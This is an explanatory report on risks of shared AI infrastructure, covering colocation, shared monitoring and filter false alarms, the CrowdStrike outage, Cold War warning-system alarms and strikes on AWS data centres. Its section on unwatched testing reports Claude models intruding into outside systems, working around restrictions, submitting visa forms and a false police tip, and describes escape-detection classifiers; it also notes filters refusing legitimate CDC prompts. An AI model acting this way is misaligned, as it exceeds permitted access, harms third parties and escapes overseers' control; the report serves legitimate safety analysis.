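Many data centres rent racks to several companies, which share the building's power, cooling and network connections. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), this arrangement, called colocation, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American developer's racks may stand next to those of a Chinese company that the Chinese government can require to help with intelligence work. Shah and Feldman worry less about hacking than about the short-term contractors who constantly replace equipment, one of whom could tamper with a neighbouring company's machines.

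They see the greatest risk in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for scarce space and landlords seldom reveal who the other tenants are. American rules do not yet adequately address this risk. A January 2025 rule would have required developers to keep model weights on servers separate from other companies' data, but it is effectively dead.

Shah and Feldman cite no case of a tenant stealing model weights from a neighbour, though such a theft could go unnoticed for a long time. By their figures, about four-fifths of computing capacity is outside colocation, which limits the problem. Customers that run critical systems should still ask who the landlord's other tenants are, because a contract with a developer or host rarely mentions them.

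### Whether large hosts defend better

Defenders of shared infrastructure reply that most customers would do worse alone. A large host can patch a flaw like the one in Nvidia's toolkit for thousands of customers at once, whereas a hospital with its own server has to notice the announcement and install the patch itself.

A closed network doesn't guarantee safety either. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites an American official who said this was an authorised exercise, not an outside attack. Warner's claim is second-hand, and the agency has issued no statement, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out. If the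 claim is even roughly right, many hospitals and utilities would probably do no better against a model like Mythos.

The reply is strongest where a host takes over work that the customer would otherwise do badly. It is much weaker for a supplier like Salesloft, whose Drift product gave an intruder a new way in without replacing any of Cloudflare's defences. Salesforce's platform and Cloudflare's network were both sound, but the intruder could still steal data because they had a valid token.

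Even a very secure shared host makes it possible for one breach to reach all its customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 700 organisations running their own systems each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, and that a host has a 1% chance of one that reaches all of them. Moving to the host cuts each organisation's risk by four-fifths and lowers the expected number of victims from 35 a year to 7. But if breaches at separate organisations are independent, more than 60 in one year would be extremely unlikely, whereas with the host there is a 1% chance each year that all 700 are breached together.

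A single hospital should accept that trade-off, but a government that has to keep hospitals, banks and the grid running at the same time has reason to hesitate. The 1% may also be too low, because a host that serves 700 critical customers will draw skilled attackers who would not have targeted most of them individually.

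## When monitoring itself is shared

Developers and hosts watch their systems for intruders, faults and misuse, usually with one set of filters and logs for all customers, from grid operators and banks to students. A monitor that lets a developer inspect and stop a customer's system can also let in an intruder or a bad update. But if the customer blocks the monitor's access, the developer can't tell when the model is failing.

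### What developers watch and what they keep

Developers need different data to detect different problems. Faults in the service appear in error codes and response times, which don't include what a customer asked. Developers can often spot a stolen key without reading any text, from odd sign-in locations or a sudden jump in requests. To find silent degradation or misuse, such as help with an intrusion, they need the prompts and answers. For misuse, they often need text from several sessions, because attackers split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless.

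Ordinary business terms let developers keep customers' prompts and answers for a limited time. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI kept text from its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and longer if the law required it. Anthropic's terms that year also set a 30-day limit, but if its filters flagged a prompt as breaking the usage policy, it could keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. Both companies offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they did not store the text after sending the answer, though Anthropic still kept the filters' results. Developers revise these terms often, so operators of critical systems should go by their own contracts.

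A court can also override the terms. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to save new data ended that September. A clinic on an ordinary contract could have had its text kept for months because of a lawsuit it had no part in.

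Government arrangements vary more. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, lets an agency run the service inside its own part of Microsoft's cloud and manage the security itself. Anthropic told the courts that it cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude on classified networks. OpenAI said that its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon for classified work kept its models in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI runs, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. If those filters can block a request, OpenAI can intervene in classified work in a way that Anthropic cannot.

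### A wider view and a wider opening

A developer that can examine many customers' traffic will notice things that no single customer could. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, the grid engineer's assistant, at 300 answers a day, would produce one about every nine years. Ten thousand customers of that size would together receive three a day. The developer can also notice attackers this way. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes hacking operations in which the intruders, some of them suspected state-sponsored groups, used Claude. Its staff identified and disrupted these operations over six months, while each victim could have known only about its own case.

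Shared monitoring tools can also give attackers a way in. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Monitoring software was a good entry point because it connects to nearly everything on a network and its traffic looks normal. Stored logs are also a target, and the Drift thieves found working tokens in Cloudflare's support cases.

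Limiting what a developer can see makes faults harder to diagnose, as Anthropic found when it investigated the serving faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Anthropic said its privacy rules, which limited the conversations engineers could read, protected users but kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. This happened on the company's own servers. When a model runs on a customer's closed network, the developer sees nothing unless the customer reports it.

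### False alarms

Attackers are rare among a developer's customers, so even an accurate filter flags mostly honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million business accounts, and 100 of them belong to attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand will flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. If the developer automatically suspended every flagged account, about ten out of eleven suspensions would be mistaken.

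Monitoring may wrongly flag critical customers more often than the average account, because a utility's security staff send prompts much like an intruder's when they test their own defences. Claude also refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025. Developers don't publish how often they wrongly suspend critical customers, so the size of the problem is unknown. The closest thing to a measured case is Cloudflare's outage, when some customers' sites mistook real visitors for bots.

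Filters also change. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the filters to new threats. One safeguard, against using the model to develop frontier language models, was at first invisible to users. Anthropic apologised for it and made it visible. If staff at a critical customer don't know that a filter has acted, they may assume a poor answer is the best the model can do, and won't think to appeal.

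### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The best-documented case of a monitor breaking the system it monitors comes from ordinary computer security. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on customers' Windows computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, so if that part crashes, the whole computer crashes. It loads early during startup so that it can catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs.

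CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program go through extensive testing, including certification by Microsoft. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe newly observed attack behaviour. The company classes these files as configuration data, and the ones it sent after a version was certified were not included in that testing.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file built on the template accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July a new file required a specific value for that input. The program tried to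 read the missing input, ran past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. Many machines restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch this. All 12 of its automated test cases used the wildcard for the 21st input. The first files it sent to customers did too, so their success showed only that the other 20 inputs worked. A separate program, the validator, checked each new file before release, but it relied on the same wrong number of inputs, 21, so it passed the faulty file. The check was therefore much less independent than it looked. CrowdStrike had run the template's first file on test machines but had not required the same for later ones.

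The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not help machines that could no longer start. On many of them, technicians had to delete the file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. Microsoft estimated that the update hit about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, which lists hospitals and airlines among the organisations disrupted. The update also disrupted banks, broadcasters and some American emergency call centres, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, with health care and banking losing the most. The update did this much damage while hitting a small share of computers because so many critical organisations used Falcon. By 29 July, ten days after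 the update, about 99% of the usual number of Falcon installations were online again.

CrowdStrike then corrected the count, made the program check the length of the list before reading it, and began testing every new file. It now sends files to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. Customers can now decide where and when the files go out. Before the failure, they could delay new versions of the program but not these files, so a hospital that stayed one version behind still crashed.

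These measures slow the delivery of files that help defences keep up with attackers, and the last customers in a staged release wait longest for them. Moving Falcon out of the kernel would limit the damage from a future mistake, and SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike promised to work with Microsoft on safer access. But the company argues that Windows doesn't yet let a security product do its whole job from outside it.

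The filters for a hosted model run on the AI developer's machines, so engineers could undo a bad update in one place, within minutes if they recognised the problem. Until then, the update could affect every customer at once. A customer that runs the filters on its own network is more like Falcon's customers and has the same reason to try each update on a few machines first.

### When nobody is watching

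Claude models got into three outside organisations during tests, largely unnoticed. This is an example of the third failure, in which each party counts on another. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring used on released models, as is usual when testers measure what a model can do. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day.

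Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Having Claude review the behaviour of Claude models was perhaps the only way to read so much, but models tend to accept errors they would make themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than a search by a different model would be.

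Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases in which Claude worked around restrictions and submitted forms on real websites, some of them run by American federal, state and local agencies. The company judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) adds that a test model had sent 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

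On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about the tip and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The police's own simple spam filter had contained the harm at once by keeping the tip from investigators, while Anthropic, which had the full transcript, took ten weeks to notice.

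These agencies did not need a contract with Anthropic to be affected. A customer can negotiate over monitoring and ask for prompt warning, but the owner of a public web form has no contract to rely on. White House officials responded that AI companies must report incidents immediately, but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, extending an earlier ban that covered only some high-risk and cyber tests. The suspension will last until the company is satisfied that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. New safeguards blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them, but engineers already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards would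 catch behaviour nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one safeguard for test environments, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test does little harm, but the same response during a hospital's night shift or a power restoration could do more harm than the behaviour that triggered it.

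### Who should do the monitoring

| Who monitors | What they are well placed to notice | What the arrangement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Misuse and rare faults across many customers | Customers' text, and service to all of them if a filter errs |
| Customer | Answers that are wrong for its own work | Little outside its own network |
| Third party | Faults that developer and customer both have reasons to overlook | Another holder of logs or access |
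| Developer or third party, through one-way log export | Much of what the logs contain, after a delay | Whatever text the logs include |

A customer that does its own monitoring keeps its data and decides for itself when to stop the system. It also needs staff who can judge the answers, and most British financial firms don't claim a deep understanding of the AI they buy. Pooling the work through an outside specialist would help small hospitals and utilities. The METR episode modestly supports using outsiders, since just preparing the files for one exposed a gap. But an outsider with many clients becomes a shared point of failure itself. All four of Anthropic's intrusions occurred in tests built by the same partner.

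One-way export is meant to let someone inspect a system without being able to control it. It usually uses a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Nuclear power plants use diodes to send readings from control systems to office networks. A utility could send its AI logs to the developer in the same way, and an intruder at the developer could not use the link to reach the utility. The developer could not use the link to stop the model either, and would have to telephone the utility. It also could not request a missing record over the link, so the utility would have to send important records more than once.

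Whether a diode helps depends on what the customer fears. A power company worries mostly about commands coming in, and an outward-only link protects against that. A military command worries at least as much about secrets getting out, so classified networks often use diodes to let information in and nothing out. Sending prompts out of such a network would defeat its purpose. The military command could instead release totals that an officer has checked, such as how many standard test questions the model failed that week. The developer could learn from these that its model had got worse, but seldom why.

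## What nuclear command and warning systems show

Long before AI, armed forces faced the problem of monitoring systems that stopped reporting. In the 1960s the US Air Force watched for Soviet missiles through a few distant radars, and it duplicated the lines to headquarters so that no single fault could cut them all. In 1961 the lines failed anyway, and in 1967 the radars stopped giving usable data. Both times, officers had a few minutes to judge whether the cause was a technical problem or the start of a nuclear war.

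### The alarm of November 1961

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) then consisted of two radar stations, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. They scanned the Arctic, which lay on the shortest route for Soviet missiles. The stations sent their data to the Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, which passed it on to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, near Omaha, Nebraska. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington Star article that the CIA kept in its files, is the fullest early account of the alarm.

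At about 5 a.m., lights on a board at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed that something had gone wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The officers on duty knew that an enemy planning a massive strike might well destroy the radars first. They told SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and called Colorado Springs to check, but those lines were dead too.

Neither explanation seemed likely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike and had judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and bring about its own destruction. On the other hand, SAC had so many duplicate circuits that in theory it could not lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same moment.

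Without waiting to find out, Power picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. The hydrogen bombs were already on board, and each crew had its list of targets. At headquarters, his staff prepared for war while looking for a fault in their equipment.

The lines came back after just over four minutes. The radars were unharmed, and nobody had attacked Colorado Springs. Power let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bomber force was ready to take off. He then returned them to routine alert.

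Power acted before he knew whether the silence meant an attack because checking could have left the bombers too little time to get ready. Soviet missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, and the bombers needed 12½ minutes, which left two and a half minutes of slack. If there had been an attack and Power had spent four minutes checking, the bombers would have had only about 11 minutes. This is an extreme case of the tight coupling that Perrow described.

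*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, describes two routes for data from each of the stations at Thule and Clear. One route from Thule ran by undersea cable to Newfoundland, and then by microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other, fully working only since mid-September 1961, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, where commercial circuits took over. From Clear, one route followed the Alaska Highway, and the other used an undersea cable to Washington State and telephone lines through California. All four routes ended at Colorado Springs, which forwarded the data to Omaha. The study does not describe the November failure, but a fault near Colorado Springs could evidently have cut SAC off from both radars and the Air Defense Command at once.

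Fryklund wrote that the backup lines "all ran together at one point". The military had corrected this apparent design mistake by the time the article appeared, but would not disclose the exact cause, and later accounts disagree about it. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog about disasters, dates the alarm to 24 November and blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave link near Colorado Springs. Mental Floss, a popular magazine, blames an overheated motor at a relay station. *Threatening Coincidence*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, blames a switch belonging to the telephone company AT&T. It also says SAC lost contact with three radar stations, although the third, at Fylingdales in England, did not begin working until 1963. All three accounts place the fault at a single point in Colorado, and any of these causes could have disabled backup lines that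 ran through that point.

The accounts also differ on what ended the alarm. In Fryklund's version, it ended when the lines returned. Disaster-Wise adds that SAC used short-wave radio to establish that no attack had taken place, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung credits direct contact between an American bomber and one of the radar stations. If either is right, SAC had a communication path that did not run through Colorado. Fryklund wrote within months, but he relied on officials who were anxious to show that an accidental war had been impossible. They stressed that even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and that commanders would have had at least two hours to check before the final order.

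By moving the bombers without launching them, Power gained most of the time he needed and could still reverse the decision. If he had first ordered them to take off, almost all of the planes that stood ready 12½ minutes later could have been in the air and heading for their targets, even though the lines had come back several minutes earlier.

A year earlier, the system had raised an alarm that was easier to dismiss. On 5 October 1960, days after the Thule radar began operating, it detected the rising moon, and the display in Colorado Springs went to its highest alarm level. Ray reports that the staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no points of impact. People can compare the details of a false signal with what a real attack would look like, which they can't do when a line goes dead.

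### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 the warning radars, which by then included Fylingdales, showed signs of jamming. The Middle East was days from war, and American forces were fighting in Vietnam. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of their radars as a possible act of war, because an enemy might jam them just before attacking the United States.

The noise came from the Sun. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), reconstructed the day from scientific records and the memories of people involved, some of whom co-wrote the study. The Sun produced a series of radio bursts, and the third was the largest recorded until then at some frequencies. Nobody measured it at 440 megahertz, the radars' frequency, but readings at higher and lower frequencies make a very strong burst there virtually certain. In late May the Sun stays above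 the horizon nearly all day in the far north, and late that day it was low in the sky and in view of all three stations. The radar at Thule was particularly well aligned with it.

SAC put additional bombers on "ready to launch" status, according to CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*. None took off, though EARTH's *Benchmarks* notes that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway and that no detailed accounts exist of what each base did.

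Weather officers stopped the escalation by persuading senior commanders that the Sun was the likely cause of the interference. The Air Force had opened a solar forecasting centre in autumn 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved it into the headquarters of NORAD, the American-Canadian command that received the radar data. When NORAD's command post asked whether the Sun was active, the forecaster Arnold Snyder answered, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," and then gave the details. National Geographic reports that the staff took about ten minutes to conclude that the interference was natural.

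They had evidence that did not come from the radars, because solar observatories sent them reports by telephone and teletype. They worked in the same headquarters as the people who needed that evidence, and they had routinely briefed NORAD before the storm. Two years earlier, commanders had no such unit to consult.

The storm also disrupted the radio links that SAC used to talk to its aircraft. If SAC had launched its bombers, it might have been unable to recall them, and Knipp and colleagues write that crews had orders to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. Officials had told Fryklund instead that bombers would turn back unless they received a further order, in which case a radio blackout would have brought them home rather than sent them on to their targets. Whichever rule applied, the storm had degraded both the warning system and SAC's ability to reverse a mistaken response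 to it.

It is unclear how close the United States came to launching its bombers. Knipp told CBS News that she did not know whether the country had been on the verge of it or whether "cooler heads" had prevailed all along. The episode led the Air Force to greatly expand its solar forecasting. On 15 July 2002, after a strong flare, its forecasters warned a space operations unit of radio interference, and a radar site confirmed that it had picked up "multiple inbounds", which were false readings caused by the Sun.

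### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Nobody had attacked the radars in 1961 or 1967. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has studied what might happen if somebody did attack such systems in a war that both sides wanted to keep non-nuclear. He describes the danger of entanglement, in which the same facilities serve nuclear and non-nuclear missions, so that an attack on one mission also harms the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and also alert the defences that shoot down non-nuclear ones.

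*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes four changes that make it more dangerous for nuclear and conventional forces to share command and warning systems. Non-nuclear weapons, including anti-satellite missiles, cyberattacks and precise conventional missiles, can increasingly reach these systems. The United States, and probably Russia and China, depend more on equipment that serves both kinds of forces. Cost-cutting after the Cold War removed backups from the American system, though too little is public to say whether the same happened elsewhere. All three countries are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an enemy's command and communication systems. Acton calls an attack "incidental" if it is meant to weaken conventional forces but also damages the nuclear command system.

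*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) identifies three mechanisms by which incidental attacks could lead to nuclear use. The oldest idea is crisis instability, in which a country fears it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them soon. Suppose China planned to launch its missiles on warning of an incoming strike, and the United States destroyed Chinese warning radars to help its aircraft in a conventional war. China's leaders might then fear that they could no longer detect an attack on their missiles in time to fire them.

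In misinterpreted warning, the country under attack mistakes the purpose of the attack. If American defences were shooting down Russia's or China's conventional missiles, either country might attack the satellites that support those defences. Officials in Washington could mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike and respond with threats or nuclear alerts, which the other side could misread in turn. Acton adds that a country might mistake an intrusion meant only to spy on its warning system for an attempt to disable it.

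The third mechanism is the damage-limitation window. Damage limitation means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them, to reduce the harm they do. The United States openly plans for this and needs working command and intelligence systems to do it. If those systems came under threat during a conventional war, officials might fear that the chance to limit damage would be gone by the time the war turned nuclear, and so act earlier. Acton does not think such an operation could prevent Russia or China from retaliating, but leaders might not understand how likely it was to fail, or might be unwilling to give up the option.

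The small number of satellites makes this a practical problem. *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton 2018) stated that once older systems retired, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, backed up by a few ground stations and aircraft. The head of US Space Command said in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could leave the country unable to watch all possible launch sites continuously. Those counts are now out of date. The US Space Development Agency has since launched the first satellites of a planned larger network in low orbit, including eight that track missiles.

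### Objections to the theory, and replies

No war has become nuclear in any of these ways, and Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa argue that this is not due to chance. *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa 2021) mostly criticizes the idea that a leader must "use it or lose it". They call this a false dilemma, because a leader who fears losing the country's nuclear weapons can send submarines to sea, disperse mobile missiles, retaliate with conventional weapons, negotiate or even surrender. Firing first at a country that can still retaliate is almost always worse than any of these, since it invites the attack the leader fears.

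They also doubt that the defenders would have time to respond. If radar detects a bomber 100 kilometres away flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, the bomber arrives in six minutes. In that time the defenders would have to identify the aircraft, inform their leaders, decide on nuclear war and carry out the order. Many American aircraft are stealthy, so the defenders might have no warning at all.

Kroenig and Massa argue that entanglement could make war less likely. Mixing nuclear and conventional missiles gives an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a successful first strike harder. An attacker may also leave dual-use systems alone for fear of the consequences.

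Their historical evidence begins with the Korean War, when Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999, and again in later clashes. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States destroyed much of Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. None of these conflicts escalated in the way the theory predicts.

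This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Kroenig and Massa themselves describe the Gulf War as an imperfect analogue and note that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers. There are also few cases. If Korea, the Gulf War and the Indian-Pakistani clashes of 1999, 2002 and 2019 had each carried a one-in-ten chance of escalation, there would still have been a 59% chance that none of them escalated. Most of the cases also concern aircraft, not attacks on a nuclear power's command or warning systems.

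In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* (2021), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper for the US military, Bahney and Péczeli argue that the main danger of intermingling lies in attacks on shared command and warning systems. Citing Kroenig and Massa, they accept that countries have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They also see little danger in basing nuclear and conventional forces together.

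Bahney and Péczeli say such attacks would be tempting early in a crisis. A cyberattack or a jammed satellite link may cause no casualties, be reversible, and go unseen by the public and other countries. It would also show a willingness to take risks and bring a military advantage if fighting followed. But military planners might not foresee the effect on the other side's nuclear forces, and might then mistake a harsh response to their attack for new hostility. Bahney and Péczeli also argue that Russian and Chinese strategists have paid too little attention to this danger. If they are right, Kroenig and Massa cannot count on fear of entanglement to restrain Russia and China.

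The remaining disagreement is about how leaders reason under pressure. Kroenig and Massa say that supporters of the theory rely on rational incentives, and that an irrational leader might launch a nuclear attack for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday". But rational people can also misread evidence. In 1961 SAC's officers reasoned sensibly from the false belief that their lines could not all fail together, and Power put half the bomber force on the runways. The case also supports Kroenig and Massa in one respect, because Power had several options and chose one he could reverse.

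Both alarms therefore show that capable officers can suspect an attack when there is none, but not that such a mistake leads to nuclear war. Both also happened when the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other. In a war, a real attack would be much more likely, and officers would have more reason to believe one was under way. The theory describes a plausible danger of unknown size, which is a good reason to take modest precautions and a weaker reason to give up useful weapons.

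### Dispersal instead of separation

Acton sees two serious obstacles to the obvious remedy, which is to build one command system for nuclear forces and another for everything else. Two systems would cost much more than one. And because some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, a warning system often can't tell which kind is coming, so no one could assign one set of satellites to detect nuclear attacks and another to detect conventional ones.

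Bahney and Péczeli add that separation reduces the danger only if the enemy believes the systems are separate. If the enemy wrongly thought that a purely nuclear satellite also helped conventional forces, it might attack the satellite anyway, and the consequences could be worse than those of attacking a shared one.

Acton would instead place perhaps 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that other organisations launch for other purposes, military and possibly civilian. The United States did something similar for communications during the Cold War with AFSATCOM. Each sensor would be less capable than those on today's large warning satellites, but the network could lose several and still work. Acton suggests that the savings might also pay for a few dedicated satellites. If the United States had to choose, Acton would choose the dispersed sensors, because a system that it can protect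 only by threatening nuclear war is not worth the risk.

This reduces the effect of each loss but does not end the entanglement. A civilian satellite that carried a warning sensor would take on a nuclear role, and its owner would share the risk. The sensors would also need separate routes to the ground, because thirty sensors reporting through one ground station would repeat the mistake of 1961.

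Bahney and Péczeli suggest another approach, which is to build warning sensors too coarse to help with much besides detecting launches. An enemy could verify these limits by observing the sensor's size or its distance from Earth. They do not think this would work for communication satellites, because there is no obvious way to prove that a satellite could never send data faster, so they too would spread small transmitters across many satellites.

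Acton believes countries should begin with measures they can take alone. The simplest is to make sure military planners know about the danger. A senior official, such as the US under secretary of defense for policy, could be responsible for raising it when the military writes war plans and buys equipment. Planners who knew that an enemy might attack a satellite for conventional reasons would have more reason for restraint. Bahney and Péczeli would give the job to dedicated teams in each country's military headquarters, which could object to plans in peacetime and advise commanders during a crisis.

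Changing the forces themselves is harder. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and depends on rapid reinforcement, so in a war with Russia the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to buy time. Acton points out that stationing more troops in the Baltic states would reduce the need for such strikes, although Russia would certainly find that provocative.

Countries can also state publicly how seriously they would take an attack. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Acton thinks an enemy would not believe this, because such an attack might kill nobody, while the response could start a war that killed millions. He recommends milder language. Kroenig and Massa also doubt that the threat is credible, and recommend more redundancy and better defences for the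 satellites. The dispute over the theory makes no practical difference here, since both sides want a system that can survive an attack.

The joint measures Acton proposes include a limit on long-range gliding missiles in a future American-Russian arms treaty, an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, and a norm against any cyber interference with command systems. The altitude limit would protect the most important satellites, which are in very high orbits. Acton admits that the test limit and the cyber norm would be very hard to define and implement, and in 2019 he thought that even starting serious talks would be a breakthrough. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but the pledge doesn't cover cyberattacks or other kinds of anti-satellite weapons.

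### What applies to AI infrastructure

The 1961 failure happened because the backups shared a point that the people in charge did not know about, and AI services could fail in almost the same way. A military command with two AI developers, two hosts and two telecom carriers could make the same mistake if all its traffic entered headquarters through one building. The command can check for this by physically tracing each line, which takes time but requires no new technology.

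An AI outage is usually less likely to look like an attack, because AI services fail so often. Suppose faults interrupt a command's hosted model ten times a year, and its officers put the chance of an attack on the service at 1% a year. An interruption is then about a thousand times more likely to be a fault than an attack. If the officers believed instead that a fault could interrupt the service only once in a hundred years, the two explanations would be equally likely. SAC's belief that its lines could not all fail together made their failure more frightening. Suppliers that promise near-perfect service to armed forces could create the same problem, especially if the promise depends on backups that share a part. Frequent outages also carry a risk, since officers who are used to them may be slow to notice a real attack.

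This reassurance would weaken in a war. An attack would be far more likely, and an enemy might have good reason to strike the data centres that the command shared with other users.

Critical customers could follow the example of the solar forecasters. Someone who understands the supplier's systems, and has evidence from outside the customer's network, should be able to reach the people making decisions by a line that does not depend on the failed service. Cloudflare's engineers had access to everything, yet they took more than two hours to be confident that their 2025 outage was not an attack. A duty officer at a power company would know much less. A telephone number at the host, which staff call regularly to check that it works, would help more than another automatic alarm.

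The nuclear cases are a poorer guide to speed and consequences. Most critical customers can lose an AI model for minutes without having to make an irreversible decision. A hospital that wrongly suspects an attack may disconnect its systems and lose a day's work, which is far less serious than launching bombers. But civilian systems can leave people less time to respond. General Power had several minutes and could choose an order that he could reverse. When the voltage dipped in Virginia in July 2024, automatic counters at many data centres disconnected them from the grid within seconds, before anyone could ask what was happening.

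Ownership is also different. The military organisation that depended on the lines into Colorado Springs had the authority to get them changed, and they no longer ran together by the time Fryklund's article appeared, about four months after the alarm. If a hospital's two AI developers turned out to share a host, the hospital could complain or change supplier, but it could not order either company to move to another host.

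## Shared data centres as targets in war

A military command that runs its AI models in a commercial data centre gives its enemy a reason to attack a building that also serves banks and shops. Iran acted on that reasoning on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began an offensive against it. Its drones hit data centres in the Gulf that belong to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, this was the first documented deliberate military attack on commercial data centres.

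### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which have separate power, cooling and network connections. All the zones of a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). In the United Arab Emirates, drones directly hit sites in two of the region's three zones. In Bahrain, a drone landed near a third site and damaged it. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

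IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the updates that AWS sent customers. The first UAE zone lost power at about 4 am Pacific time on 1 March, which was afternoon in the Gulf. The main storage service, which AWS had built to survive the loss of one zone, kept working normally. By the next morning in the Gulf, a second zone was down and many attempts to store or fetch data failed. Machines already running in the third zone mostly kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region, and the control panel stopped working.

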